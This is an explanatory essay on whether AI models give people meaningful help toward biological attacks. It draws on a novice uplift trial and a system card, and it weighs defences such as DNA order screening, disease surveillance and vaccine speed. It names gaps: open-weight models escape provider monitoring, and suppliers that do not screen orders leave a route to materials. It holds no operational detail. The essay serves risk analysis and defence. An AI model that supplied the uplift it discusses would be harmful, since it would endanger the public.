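The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But it may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could work only in scheduled sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially as newer tools specialize in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped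 fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

### Novices and well-resourced groups

Anthropic's assessment of a later model sounds more alarming. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic, which sells the model, judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

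The two findings are compatible. Mythos 5 came out a year after the trial began, and a well-resourced group has people who can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that this ability is why trained scientists seem to gain more from AI than their novices did. The greatest danger may then come from people with some scientific training who lack one or two skills, much like the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe described. Researchers would learn more about that danger from a trial with graduate students than from another one with beginners, and they would have to use current models.

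Providers can monitor requests for help with biological weapons, but once an open-weight model can give the same help, people can get it without being monitored. Filtering biological data out of the model's training data might delay misuse, but researchers disagree about how long.

### How fast physical defenses work

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. This screening happens while there is still time to prevent an attack, and it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used. It also covers obtaining materials, a step the trial did not test because the researchers supplied the novices with theirs. The main weakness is that nearly every supplier has to take part, because a determined buyer will look for one that doesn't screen orders.

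If an attack gets past that stage, defenders must contain the disease before it spreads widely. Suppose 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every week.

| Time before anyone notices | People infected |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1,600 |
| 8 weeks | 25,600 |
| 12 weeks | 409,600 |

If the outbreak is noticed at four weeks instead of eight, health workers have a sixteenth as many cases to trace and isolate. AI could help by spotting unusual patterns in hospital records or laboratory results. But hospitals have to collect the data and share it promptly, and many countries have little disease surveillance.

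AI can speed up vaccine design much more easily than clinical trials, which have to wait to see whether volunteers catch the disease. Design was already quick for COVID-19. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorize the vaccine until December, and most of the world waited longer. Nearly all of that time went into testing and making it. In the example above, the outbreak would have run most of its course before a vaccine arrived, unless masks, distancing and isolation slowed it down.

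A browser maker, by contrast, can get a fix to its users within days. Even Zuckerberg wants controls on dangerous materials, and Wroe in Open Forum describes him as exempting biology from his balance of power.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI favors attackers or defenders. People can tolerate some of that uncertainty about hacking because they will learn from successful attacks. With engineered diseases, a successful attack may do too much harm for people to rely on learning that way.

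### Incompetent attackers

Most people who attempt bioterrorism are very bad at it, as Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state attackers is zero, and the list leaves out people whom police caught beforehand. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax, also don't scale up to mass killing.

This is why Alexander expects a small disaster to alarm governments before a large one happens. Before AI makes attackers a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, which might mean two deaths from poisoned letters instead of one. He thinks AI probably won't improve so fast that governments miss this warning, because AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and because hacking alone will probably frighten governments into acting.

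The trial gives him some support, since only nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. But we can learn little about the worst cases from a median. If ten attacks kill nobody and the eleventh kills a million people, the median is still zero. Past failures are also evidence mainly about the kind of people who have tried so far, and AI might attract more capable people who had never thought an attack was feasible.

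Since a ban wouldn't reach models people had already downloaded, governments would still need DNA screening and disease surveillance. Both take years to build, so governments would have to start well before the warning Alexander expects.
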